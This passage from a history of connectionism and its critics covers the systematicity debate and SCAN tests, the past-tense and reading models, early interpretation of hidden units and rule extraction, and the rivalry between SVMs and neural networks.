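Smolensky also claimed that a part can vary with its context. Subtracting the pattern for "cup without coffee" from the pattern for "cup with coffee" leaves a pattern for coffee as it appears in cups, which may differ from the pattern for coffee as it appears in cans. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this would ruin reasoning. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time, not just something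 similar. This is a good objection to parts that shift with context, but not to the tensor product above, where Mary's own pattern is (1, 2) in both roles.

### Does the argument prove too much?

In 1993 the philosopher David Chalmers offered what he called the simplest refutation of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. As Russin and colleagues explain it, Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that networks are systematic because of features that all networks share, such as units that affect one another only through weighted connections. A network that implements a classical machine has these features too, so by the same reasoning it would be unsystematic, yet Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves consider such a network systematic.

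Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly answer that such a network is systematic because of its classical organisation, and that its being a network explains nothing. But this answer narrows their conclusion. If a network's organisation can explain systematicity, other kinds of organisation might explain it too, and inspecting units and weights cannot rule them out in advance. The argument then rests on their claim that classical organisation is the only known mechanism that would produce systematicity. That may have been true in 1988, but the discovery of another such mechanism would make it false.

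Chalmers also questioned the word "merely" in "merely implements". By the same reasoning, a behaviourist might say that cognitive psychology is nothing new, because every theory of the mind has to account for conditioning and behaviourism already does. But two theories can agree about one phenomenon and disagree about others. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the two sides could not be disagreeing mainly about structure, since connectionists had made many attempts to build structured representations into networks. They also held that psychology needs facts about implementation to explain how people actually perform.

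Russin and colleagues also point out that a network's success does not prove it has learned to implement a classical system, although it might have. A defender of the classical theory can answer this by calling anything that behaves systematically "classical", but then the theory only redescribes the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

### Do classical theories guarantee systematicity?

From 1997 onwards, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that neither classical nor connectionist theories can explain systematicity to the standard that Fodor and Pylyshyn had set for connectionists. Robert Hadley made a similar point in 1997.

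A small grammar shows the difficulty. The rule "a sentence is a name, a verb and a name" produces both "Mary loves Paul" and "Paul loves Mary". But a programmer can also write a rule that takes the first name from one list and the last name from another, and put Mary only on the first list and Paul only on the second. This grammar is fully classical, since it has symbols, parts and rules, but it produces "Mary loves Paul" without producing "Paul loves Mary". To get systematicity, the classical theorist has to add the assumption that every name may fill every name position. Fodor and Pylyshyn had not allowed connectionists to add such an assumption without a mechanism to enforce it.

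Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that a classical system can be made unsystematic, but they stress that this takes extra work. With three names, the plain rule for "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" allows 27 sentences, counting those that repeat a name. Allowing only Ann in the first position and only Bill and Claire in the other two reduces the number to four, but makes the rule more complicated. Classical systems are therefore systematic "by default". Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar point when they wrote that a classical theory would have to "go out of its way" to explain an unsystematic mind.

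A default is weaker than a guarantee, though. The argument assumes that minds have the simplest grammar, which is a claim about learning or evolution rather than about symbols. Real grammars are not always so simple; English, for example, allows "I saw her" but not "her saw I". Connectionists can also appeal to defaults in some cases. Once a tensor-product network has patterns for two people and two roles, it can represent either person loving the other, and a designer would have to do extra work to block one of these. Most networks have no such default, so Aizawa's objection does not rescue connectionism in general, but it does mean that both sides must explain where the right structure comes from. In response to the problem, Steven Phillips and William Wilson tried to use category theory, a branch of mathematics, to specify which symbolic theories must be systematic.

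Christoph von der Malsburg, one of the European modellers of the 1970s, writes in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism and the Brain as Basis of the Mind* (2023) that the criticism of networks was valid for its time, but complains that Fodor and Pylyshyn offered "not a single word" on how rules arise. Applying one rule to both "John loves Mary" and "Peter hates Carl" requires recognising that John and Peter are people and that loving and hating are relations between people. Human readers supply this knowledge without noticing, but neither the symbols nor the labelled units of 1988 contained it.

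### Testing networks with new combinations

*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists models by five sets of researchers that had been proposed as answers to the challenge, but adds that it was generally unclear whether they met it. There was no agreed test. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni introduced SCAN, a behavioural test of systematicity.

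SCAN has about 20,000 commands, such as "walk left", and a network has to translate each into a sequence of actions. When Lake and Baroni divided the commands at random into a training set and a test set, standard recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, got nearly everything right. They then kept "jump" out of the training set except as a one-word command. A network could still learn from "walk twice" and "look twice", but "jump twice" appeared only in the test set. The networks got about 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. Other researchers found that newer designs also did much worse on such tests than when the commands were divided at random. People did well on a modified version of the task.

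This failure looks very much like the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn had described, but it did not last. Russin and colleagues changed a network so that one part selected which word to process next and a separate part translated that word into an action. The first part could reuse a routine learned from "walk twice", and the second had already learned to translate "jump". The network's score rose to 78.4%, and another group reached 98.8% with a similar idea and a few additions such as random noise. The separation explains why the new combinations work, which brings these networks closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted than a high score alone would. It uses no explicit symbols or hand-written rules, but people designed it, so it does not explain how a brain would come to have such a separation.

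The question arose in a new way with language models, since nobody designs them for SCAN. A version of GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, scored 16.7% on a SCAN test with an ordinary prompt and 99.7% with one that led it from easier cases to harder ones. Better instructions could hardly bring a system with no grasp of the combinations to 99.7%. Critics may take the difference between the scores as a sign that the ability is fragile, but people's performance also depends on how an experimenter explains a task.

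### The 2023 study and its retest

In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Lake and Baroni tried to teach a network systematicity directly. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a long series of small invented languages. Each language had four words for coloured discs and three words for operations on them, such as repeating a disc three times. The network received a few examples from a language and a question, which it had to answer with a row of colours. One colour word appeared in the examples only by itself, as "jump" had in SCAN, and the question combined it with the operations.

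Lake and Baroni trained the network's weights on many such languages and then kept them fixed during the test. The network had to work out each new language from the examples it was given, which is called meta-learning, or learning to learn. It was nearly perfect on these new languages. In the abstract, Lake and Baroni said that they "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge". They also found that the network failed on completely new kinds of problem.

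Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the examples, generated 100 new questions and tried each question with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 questions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

Goodale and Mascarenhas looked closely at one question. With English words in place of the invented ones, it might be "red surround yellow after yellow thrice", where yellow is the held-out colour, which the examples showed only by itself. "Red surround yellow" means red, yellow, red, and "yellow thrice" means three yellows. "After" reverses the order of the two parts, so the answer is yellow, yellow, yellow, red, yellow, red. The network could solve "yellow surround yellow after yellow thrice", but it got only 46% of the variants of the first question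 right, or 64% when the examples were shuffled. With the examples in their original order, it was right 62% of the time when the held-out colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

The network also failed in more basic ways. All the operations in the training languages produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a new word that meant "repeat four times", but not one that meant "repeat nine times", or even "repeat once", which only requires leaving the disc as it is. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any operations of length four, it could not reliably learn operations of that length, even though it had been trained on lengths three and five.

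This is good evidence that the 2023 network had not learned a general ability to combine parts. It is less clear how people would do on the same questions. Some of the questions are long and confusing, and one wrong answer to the "surround" question fits another way of grouping the words. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, but they did not test this. Still, it is hard to believe that a person who understood "repeat three times" and "repeat five times" would be baffled by "repeat four times".

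### The assessments of 2024 and 2026

Russin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that networks have plausibly overcome the first half of the dilemma, while Goodale and Mascarenhas concluded in 2026 that the challenge still stands. These conclusions mostly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Russin and colleagues read the first half of the dilemma as a prediction that networks would fail to behave as people do. They judged it by behaviour and left what happens inside networks to the second half. Goodale and Mascarenhas read the whole challenge as being about explanation, so in their view even a perfect score on behavioural tests would not have met it.

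Goodale and Mascarenhas's reading is closer to the 1988 text, in which Fodor and Pylyshyn openly allow that a network could be systematic and ask what would make it so. The other reading has some basis, because they also wrote that without structured representations "gaps in cognitive competence should proliferate arbitrarily", and a reader in 1988 could reasonably expect networks to show such gaps. The prediction that networks would show them now looks wrong. Language models follow instructions about made-up words, which they could not do if they had only memorised a list of sentences.

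The two papers do disagree about behaviour when discussing the 2023 study, and there the retest has the better evidence. But Goodale and Mascarenhas go too far in concluding that current networks without special built-in constraints do not produce systematic behaviour. They tested one small network and variants of it. For language models, they cite a result that was already three years old, GPT-4's score of 58% on Lake and Baroni's task.

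Meta-learning offers the beginnings of an explanation for systematicity. Russin and colleagues suggest that children may learn to combine parts because they keep meeting problems where doing so helps. If so, all normal adults would be systematic because they have all had this kind of experience. One prediction of this proposal is that older children should combine rules better than younger ones, and there is some evidence that they do. The proposal would not show that every possible mind must be systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's own question was how nature produces systematic minds, which a theory of learning could plausibly answer.

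The proposal still has large gaps. Language models learn from far more text than any child hears, and if animals are systematic, as Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed, language cannot be the only source of systematicity. No one knows whether the networks that succeed have rediscovered classical rules or found something else. Russin and colleagues expect the answer to lie between the two, and they hope to find out through mechanistic interpretability.

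### What the argument changed

Olazaran describes the controversy over the systematicity argument at some length, but he does not connect it with any grant, appointment or rejected paper. Financial and institutional support for neural network research was growing at the time. By 1989 most of the major American funding agencies had programmes on neural networks, the European Community was starting its own, and West Germany had begun the largest national programme in Europe. Four new journals devoted to networks appeared in 1989 and 1990.

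This growth does not prove that the argument had no effect, since the field might have grown even faster without it. But most of the people joining had little reason to care, because work such as handwriting recognition did not require explaining why all minds are systematic. In a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers that Olazaran cites, 34% came from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and 18% from computer science. Only about 5% came from psychology and cognitive science, the fields Fodor and Pylyshyn were addressing.

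The argument is more likely to have had an effect within psychology, linguistics and philosophy. Russin and colleagues write that arguments of this kind led many people to dismiss networks as models of human cognition, and that the networks' failure to combine parts hindered their acceptance as such models. They know the field well, but they do not document any particular decision. Olazaran finished his study in 1991, so it does not cover whom university departments hired in the following decade.

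The charge that networks could not explain systematicity had its clearest effect on publication among people who worked on networks. It gave at least some of them a reason to build new ones. Smolensky devised tensor products partly in reply, and Lake and Baroni presented their 2023 study as an answer to the charge.

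## Models of human data and the first attempts to read networks, 1986–2000

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument covered networks in general. The next article in the same volume of *Cognition*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince, criticized a single network in detail. That network modeled how children learn the English past tense, and Rumelhart and McClelland had presented it in 1986 as evidence that people can speak in accordance with a rule without having the rule in their heads.

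### The past-tense model

Young children often say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again. Because adults don't say "goed", psychologists took it as a sign that the child had learned a rule. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland set out to get the same sequence from a network that contained no rule.

The network had to turn the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. A set of input units has no order, so Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" becomes start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 sounds there are nearly 43,000 possible triples, too many for their computers, so they used units for combinations of features, such as "stop consonant, vowel, nasal". The network had 460 of these units for the verb and 460 for its past tense, with an adjustable weight from each verb unit to each past-tense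 unit. It had no hidden units and learned by Rosenblatt's rule, and whether an output unit turned on was partly random.

They trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, ten times each, and it did well on them. Then they added 410 verbs, most of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. After the new verbs came in, answers like "gived" became stronger than the correct ones for about 20 passes, and then faded.

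Rumelhart and McClelland used a small network to show why a model can learn an exception, start getting it wrong, and then learn it again. Each of the network's 18 input patterns has one active unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either unit 7 or unit 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8. The only exception is 1-4-7, which stays 1-4-7. After training on the exception and one regular pattern, the network got each output unit right about 90% of the time. When they trained it on all 18 patterns, it began to swap the exception as well, because 17 of every 18 examples changed the weights in favor of swapping. Once it made few mistakes on the regular patterns, most of the remaining corrections came from the exception, and after 500 passes it nearly always got that right too.

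The full network also produced over 90% of the correct features for 86 verbs it had not been trained on. It gave "clung" for "cling", and both "weeped" and "wept" for "weep". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child can learn the past tense without working out the rules, or even realising that there are any.

### Pinker and Prince's two complaints

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, admired the model's precision, which they thought almost unheard of in research on children's language. But by their count, it failed seriously on 20 of the 72 new regular verbs. It produced no clear answer for six of these, and it turned "mail" into "membled" and "tour" into "toureder".

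The triples caused other problems. The network could not distinguish *albal* ("straight") from *albalbal* ("ramrod straight") in the Australian language Oykangand, because both words break into the same set of triples. It had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense because they sound alike. It could also learn to reverse a word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to copy one, although no known language uses reversal in this way.

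The training schedule most weakened the claim about children. Rumelhart and McClelland raised the share of regular verbs in the training set from 20% to 80% just before the network began making errors such as "gived", and this change caused its errors to follow the children's pattern. Pinker and Prince checked the records of several children and found that regular verbs stayed at about half of their vocabulary, with no jump before the errors.

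These were mistakes in one model, and other researchers could try to fix them. In a letter about the paper, Pinker and Prince said they had never claimed that such networks were in principle unable to learn the past tense. In the early 1990s Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained networks on a gradually growing set of verbs and got errors like "goed". In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network that correctly formed the past tense of nearly all the regular verbs it had not seen.

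Pinker and Prince's complaint about explanation would apply even to a network that made no mistakes. The regular past-tense ending sounds different in "walked", "jogged" and "sweated", depending on the last sound of the verb. The same three forms, chosen in the same way, appear in "hooked", "long-nosed" and "one-handed", which aren't past tenses. The endings of "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses" follow a parallel pattern. A linguist can state the pattern once, as a fact about which sounds English allows together at the end of a word. A network trained only on past tenses learns it as a fact about past tenses, and the plural would need another network. Pinker and Prince counted about eleven places where the pattern occurs. Eleven separate networks could just as easily have learned eleven different patterns, so they would not explain why English has only one.

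They also showed that researchers could not use the children's errors to decide between networks and rules. In their sketch of a rule learner, each candidate rule gains strength whenever a new verb fits it, and an answer's score is how well its rule matches the verb times the rule's strength. At first "spoke" scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and "speaked" scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. When the regular rule's strength reaches 4, "speaked" scores 0.8 and beats "spoke". Two quite different mechanisms therefore make the same error for much the same reason, which is a small example of the cognitive version of the objection.

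The argument from eleven networks is weaker than it looks, because a modeller need not use a separate network for each ending. One network with shared hidden units might learn the sound pattern once. Pinker and Prince answered that if designers have to arrange a network's parts to match the linguist's components, the linguist's theory provides the explanation. Prince and Pinker (1988) wrote that networks general enough to compute anything "can explain nothing without an appeal to the rules" they implement. That is fair when a designer has built the rules in, but if training alone produced the sharing, the explanation would have to include the training.

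Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), two connectionists looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear who had won. By then both sides had found evidence that could distinguish the theories better than children's errors had. McClelland and Patterson, for example, argued that children acquire the regular ending gradually, and that its use depends on a verb's sound and meaning. A rule that applies equally to any verb stem would not show this dependence.

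Kirov and Cotterell's network mastered the English past tense, but it is a doubtful model of English speakers. Maria Corkery and colleagues found in 2019 that how well it matched people's choices for made-up verbs varied from one training run to the next, and that an older rule-based model matched those choices better.

### Is a network that reads a theory of reading?

In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and McClelland published a network that learned to pronounce about 2,900 one-syllable words from their spelling, and got about 97% of them right. The usual theory was that readers had two routes from print to speech, one through a memory for whole words and the other through a set of rules for unfamiliar ones. Seidenberg and McClelland claimed that one route was enough.

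Michael McCloskey, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that a network like Seidenberg and McClelland's model of reading is neither a theory nor a simulation of one. Seidenberg and McClelland had described the units and the training in detail, but they could not say exactly what the trained network had learned about English spelling, how it pronounced "pint" differently from "mint", or which of its many properties made it match human readers. It was therefore unclear what they were claiming about people.

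McCloskey compared networks to animal models. A monkey's visual system resembles a person's, and researchers can do experiments on it that they could never do on people, but a monkey is not a theory of vision, because someone still has to work out how it sees. Networks could be useful in the same way, since a researcher can train as many as needed, damage them and record every unit. The comparison may be a little generous to networks, because learning the same task is a weaker reason to expect similar mechanisms than inheriting much of the visual system from common ancestors, as monkeys and people did.

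Seidenberg replied in 1993 with *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, in which he distinguished using networks to implement an existing theory from using them as a source of a few general principles that apply in many areas. Goldsmith's *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (1998) quotes Seidenberg's distinction between descriptive theories, which organise the data from a set of experiments, and explanatory theories, which rely on a few concepts with independent support.

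One of Seidenberg's examples was that people are slow to read a rare word with an unusual pronunciation, such as "pint", but not a common one, such as "have". He could explain this by how a network learns, without interpreting any of its hidden units. Training on "mint" and "hint" changes weights that "pint" also uses, which makes the network worse at pronouncing "pint". Training on "gave" and "save" interferes with "have" in the same way, but "have" comes up so often that its own training outweighs their effect.

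The modeller chooses the layout of a network's units, but that layout does not settle whether the trained network has one route or two. In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, Coltheart called this a question about "functional architecture", which develops during training and may be very hard to discover. David Plaut and McClelland had searched a later reading network for hidden units reserved for exceptions like "pint", and found none. Coltheart pointed out that the network had 100 hidden units and about 700 exceptions to learn, too few units to give each exception its own. The modellers' arbitrary choice of the number of hidden units might therefore have decided the result.

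Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, imagined a historian who trains a network on the conditions before past uprisings. The network correctly "predicts" the French Revolution and many others, but its hidden units correspond to nothing in history or politics. Green doubted that the historian had learned anything about revolutions, and he thought psychologists were in the same position.

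Goldsmith answered that scientists, not models, put forward theories, and that a good modeller treats a network as an experimental subject. Plaut and Tim Shallice had done this in 1993 with networks that simulate deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which brain-damaged patients confuse both words that look alike and words with related meanings. They varied the layout, the training and the definition of the task, then damaged each network. The mixture of errors hardly changed from one network to the next. In all the networks, each familiar meaning was an attractor, a pattern of activity into which similar patterns settle. This comes close to what McCloskey had asked for, because it separates the important property from incidental details, but it doesn't show whether patients' brains work the same way.

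### Reading the hidden units

Connectionists had been examining their networks' hidden units since 1986, although Green's historian gives up on the hidden units. That year, Hinton described a network that learned two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Given a person and a relation, such as "Colin" and "aunt", it had to output the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not show that Colin was English or that he belonged to the youngest generation.

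All the information about the person passed through six hidden units. Hinton examined the weights from the 24 people to each unit. One unit distinguished the English from the Italians, another represented the person's generation, and a third represented the branch of the family. Features like these make the task easier. For example, if the person belongs to the third generation and the relation points one generation up, the answer must be in the second. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees. It got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in another.

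The method worked unusually well here because each weight showed directly how one person affected one hidden unit. The layer also had only six units, so the network probably used the features they encoded. But Hinton already knew what a family tree contains, and in the *Nature* paper he and his co-authors gave simple labels to only three of the six units.

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg's 1987 network, NETtalk, took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. With 80 hidden units and over 18,000 weights, it was too large to interpret by examining each weight. Sejnowski and Rosenberg instead averaged the activity of each hidden unit for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound. They then used cluster analysis, in which a computer joined the most similar averages into groups, and those groups into larger ones. The largest division was between vowels and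 consonants, and consonants with similar sounds, such as *p* and *b*, tended to be close together.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg found much the same grouping in networks that had started from different random weights, although the roles of individual units differed. The grouping showed which patterns of activity were similar, but not how the network used that similarity. Similar sounds also require similar outputs, so any network that had learned the task might show some of this structure. In 1989 Dennis Sanger proposed multiplying each hidden unit's activity by its outgoing weight before looking for patterns, so that a very active unit with a weight near zero would have almost no effect on the analysis.

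In 1990 Jeffrey Elman used cluster analysis to examine a network that predicted the next word in a sentence. Its hidden units received a copy of their own previous activity along with each new word, which gave the network a short memory. Elman trained it on 10,000 simple sentences made from 29 words, coded so that every pair of words was equally different. The hidden units' average activity for each word still clustered into nouns and verbs. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns into people and animals.

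Elman then replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network without further training. "Zog" took the place "man" had held in the clusters. This was better evidence than the clusters alone, because Elman had changed a word and observed the effect. It showed that the surrounding words were enough to place a word in its category. It was also a small finding about language, or at least about his sentences. He had generated them from templates that used these categories, so the word order was bound to reflect the categories.

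In 1989, Michael Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the increase in the network's error when that unit is removed. Removing every unit in turn was slow, so they estimated relevance from how the error would change if a unit's output shrank slightly, which backpropagation can calculate. They removed the least relevant units and hoped to understand the smaller network that was left.

In one of their tests, a network with inputs A, B, C and D had to turn on if A and B were both on, or if all four were off. One of its two hidden units learned the first condition and the other learned the second. Without the first unit, the network failed on four of the 16 patterns, and without the second, it failed on only one. Relevance reflected this difference, but the size of the weights did not.

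Removing a unit can show that the network depends on it, but not what it represents. It can also mislead when two units do the same job, because removing only one has little effect even though the network fails without both. Mechanistic interpretability still has this problem today.

### Networks that could print their rules

Engineers had a more practical reason to want readable networks, because rival systems could show how they reached their conclusions. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to recommend treatment for blood infections, could print the rule it was using when a doctor asked "why?" A network trained on the same cases would give the doctor only a recommendation.

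In 1988 the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three increasingly demanding criteria for learning systems. A system meets the weak criterion if it performs better after seeing data. It meets the strong criterion if it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if people can understand that statement and apply it themselves. An ordinary neural network meets only the weak criterion. The strong criterion corresponds roughly to the opacity version of the objection, and the ultra-strong one to the task version, because a system meets it only if people learn more about the problem.

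Expert systems did not necessarily meet the ultra-strong criterion either. William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and in 1983 he explained why they were not enough. One rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. It did not include the reason, which is that the drug discolours growing teeth, so a student could follow the rule without understanding it.

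Rule extraction tried to get something like MYCIN's rules out of a trained network. In 1993 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik did it by simplifying the weights into each unit until they could write the unit as a rule. Mark Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, published in 1996, ignored the weights and asked the network questions. It builds a decision tree, a series of tests that lead to an answer, as follows:

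1. The network labels all the training examples. From then on, the tree is trying to match the network's answers, right or wrong.
2. TREPAN chooses the branch where more detail would help most. It multiplies the share of examples that reach the end of a branch by the share of those on which the tree disagrees with the network. A branch with 40% of the examples and 10% disagreement scores 0.04. One with 10% of the examples and 50% disagreement scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends that one first.
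3. If too few training examples reach that point, it invents more that satisfy all the tests so far, and asks the network to label them.
4. It finds the single test that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by turning it into a test of the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold".
5. It splits the branch and returns to step 2. It stops when the examples at the end of each branch almost all have the same label, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

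Decision trees often run short of data as they branch, and the invented examples solve this problem. The "at least *m* of *n*" tests suit networks because a threshold unit adds up evidence in a similar way. TREPAN can express "at least two of these three symptoms" as a single test, while an ordinary tree needs five.

Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of new cases on which the tree gave the same answer as the network.

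| Task | Network correct | Tree correct | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing heart disease | 85% | 82% | 94% |
| Recognising promoters (DNA where the copying of a gene starts) | 91% | 88% | 86% |
| Finding DNA that codes for proteins | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Telling a politician's party from voting records | 92% | 91% | 96% |

A standard program that learned a decision tree directly from the heart disease data got only 71% right. The network had learned something useful that the standard program missed, and TREPAN recovered most of it in a readable form.

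The promoter figures are less reassuring. In every 100 cases, the network made about 9 mistakes and the tree about 12, and they disagreed on 14. Each case has only two possible answers, so one of them was right whenever they disagreed. The tree must therefore have corrected five or six of the network's mistakes and added eight or nine of its own. It repeated fewer than half of the network's mistakes, so it could easily have misled anyone who wanted to know why the network went wrong.

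Craven and Shavlik judged mainly by the trees' size how easy they were to understand. They did not test whether a doctor who studied a tree became better at diagnosis, which Michie's ultra-strong criterion would require.

### Whether this held research back

Coltheart is one of the few researchers who said in print that the objection limited his interest. He was enthusiastic only about networks that the psychologist wires by hand, because it was so hard to discover how a trained network worked and he saw no reason to expect it to work as people do. His own later model of reading was wired by hand. But he had defended the two-route theory since 1978, so he had other reasons to dislike networks presented as working without it.

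Among other psychologists, the objection seems to have produced more work than it prevented. McClelland (1988) already saw connectionist models leading to new experiments, and both sides of the past-tense debate kept working on it for decades. Plaut and Shallice's study is roughly what a modeller who took McCloskey's complaint seriously would do. But some methods for reading networks were older than his article. Hinton and Elman wanted to show that their networks had learned something interesting, and would probably have looked inside them without a critic's prompting.

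The link is clearer in engineering, because Craven and Shavlik gave the difficulty of understanding trained networks as the reason for their work. By 1995 there were enough rule-extraction methods for Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle to publish a survey classifying them.

Most researchers in machine learning did not adopt Michie's standard. In 2018 Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion on people, using logic programs rather than networks. They wrote that definitions of machine learning in the 1990s came to depend on accuracy alone, because accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. If they are right, opacity cannot have counted much against a network that scored well in a published comparison. It may have mattered more to hospitals and banks, but an organisation that rejected a network for its opacity would seldom have published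 the fact.

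## Learned features and their reviewers, 1995–2012

Most machine-learning researchers in the 1990s turned from neural networks to other methods, although the networks had proved accurate enough for large-scale industrial use. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories had trained a network to read handwritten postcodes, and by the early 2000s its successors were reading between 10% and 20% of all cheques in the United States. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, date the lean years from 1995 to 2007, when network researchers had little institutional support and conferences refused their papers, although connectionism was by then overtaking symbolic AI in the scientific literature as a whole.

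### A method with one answer

The main rival was the support vector machine, or SVM, which Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik introduced in 1992, also at Bell Laboratories. In its simplest form, it separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Suppose the examples are points on a line, with "no" at 1 and 2 and "yes" at 6 and 9. Any boundary between 2 and 6 separates the classes, and the SVM puts it halfway, at 4. Only the points at 2 and 6, called the support vectors, affect this choice.

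Many tasks need a more complicated boundary, which an SVM can get by using extra features. For exclusive-or, adding the product of the two inputs is enough, and this product serves the same purpose as one of Minsky and Papert's pair detectors. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two examples that has the same effect as adding many such features, without computing each one. An SVM is therefore closely related to Rosenblatt's perceptron, whose features were also fixed.

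Training an SVM is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a solution that is worse than the best one. Two people who use the same data and settings will get the same classifier, and if it does badly, they can rule out failed training as the cause. With a neural network, a poor result could mean that the design was bad or just that the training had gone badly.

### What the guarantee covers

SVMs also came with limits on how often they would be wrong on new cases. One such limit comes from removing a training example, retraining, and testing the new classifier on that example. If the example was not a support vector, the boundary stays where it was and the classifier still gets it right, so only support vectors can cause errors in this test. The average error rate on new cases therefore cannot exceed the average share of training examples that are support vectors. If 300 of 10,000 examples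 are typically support vectors, the classifier should be wrong on at most about 3% of new cases.

Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had proved a more general limit around 1970. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples and h measures how flexible the classifier is. For a single threshold unit with 99 inputs, h is 100. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.25, so the error on new cases is very probably no more than 25 percentage points above the error in training. With a million examples, the margin shrinks to about 3 points.

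Both results hold only if new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Neither depends on knowing why the classifier works or on having good features, since an SVM with useless features will have a high training error or a great many support vectors. The results therefore partly answered the missing-theory version of the objection. But the general limit is useless for large networks. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had about 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images, so a formula of this kind could not rule out that it would be wrong every time.

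### "It's not convex"

Cardon and colleagues interviewed three French computer scientists who took part in the revival of neural networks. All three spoke anonymously, recalling a dispute their side had won. One, a pioneer of deep learning in France, said that supporters of SVMs complained that every paper was "not convex" and just a knack. He described them as mathematicians obsessed with optimisation, and said that he and his colleagues "couldn't have cared less".

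Another researcher, who worked in computer vision, remembered LeCun as a visiting professor whom nobody in the laboratory wanted to join for lunch. But he also said the networks were unpopular because they did not work very well. He said only about five laboratories in the world knew how to train them, and his was not one of them. When LeCun showed a network with ten layers, it did no better than the others. LeCun replied that there was not enough data.

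LeCun's answer turned out to be right, but researchers at the time had reason to doubt it. SVMs did very well on the small datasets of the period. According to Cardon and colleagues, even networks' good results on a set of 60,000 handwritten digits did not win over SVM users.

In 2007, after NIPS, the main conference on neural computation, had refused their papers, the network researchers held their own session nearby and bused participants there. In a talk, LeCun asked who was afraid of non-convex functions. He argued that if experiments suggest something that no theory guarantees, the theory is inadequate. This is a good reply to anyone who refuses to use a method without proof that it works, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know where the method will fail.

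### Breiman's two cultures

SVMs were not much easier to interpret than neural networks. An SVM with a kernel classifies a new case by adding up its weighted similarities to perhaps thousands of support vectors, and that sum doesn't resemble a reason for the classification. So researchers can't have turned to SVMs mainly because networks were opaque.

The statistician Leo Breiman grouped SVMs and neural networks together. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided his profession into two cultures. One assumes that a particular random process produced the data and estimates its details. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well. He thought that statisticians' almost exclusive commitment to the first culture had led to "irrelevant theory" and "questionable conclusions".

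One of Breiman's examples was a set of hepatitis patients, some of whom had died. A standard statistical model mispredicted survival for about 17% of them. Breiman's own method, the random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees, and its error rate was about 12%. It also ranked different measurements as important than the standard model did. Breiman thought people should trust the more accurate model on which measurements mattered, even though nobody could follow its workings as they could a formula.

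The British statistician David Cox found Breiman's essay thought-provoking but replied that it was based partly on a caricature of mainstream statistics. *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2020) quotes his main objection, that a model's fit is "not the primary basis for model choice" because the broader aim is to find descriptions that are "potentially causal". Bradley Efron of Stanford agreed that prediction alone is "only occasionally sufficient". He began his reply by saying that, at first glance, the essay looked like an argument "against parsimony and scientific insight, and in favor of black boxes". Twenty years later, Robert Kass, in *The Two Cultures*, thought that Breiman had mistaken one component of science for the whole.

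Breiman's best point is that a readable model that predicts badly is a poor guide to what is going on. Cox's and Efron's best point is that a model can predict well without having found any causes. For instance, a program that recognises cows by the grass they usually stand on might do well on every test photograph but fail on a cow on a beach. How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A bank only needs to know the amount on the cheque, but many vision researchers also wanted to know what makes an object recognisable.

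### Features designed by hand

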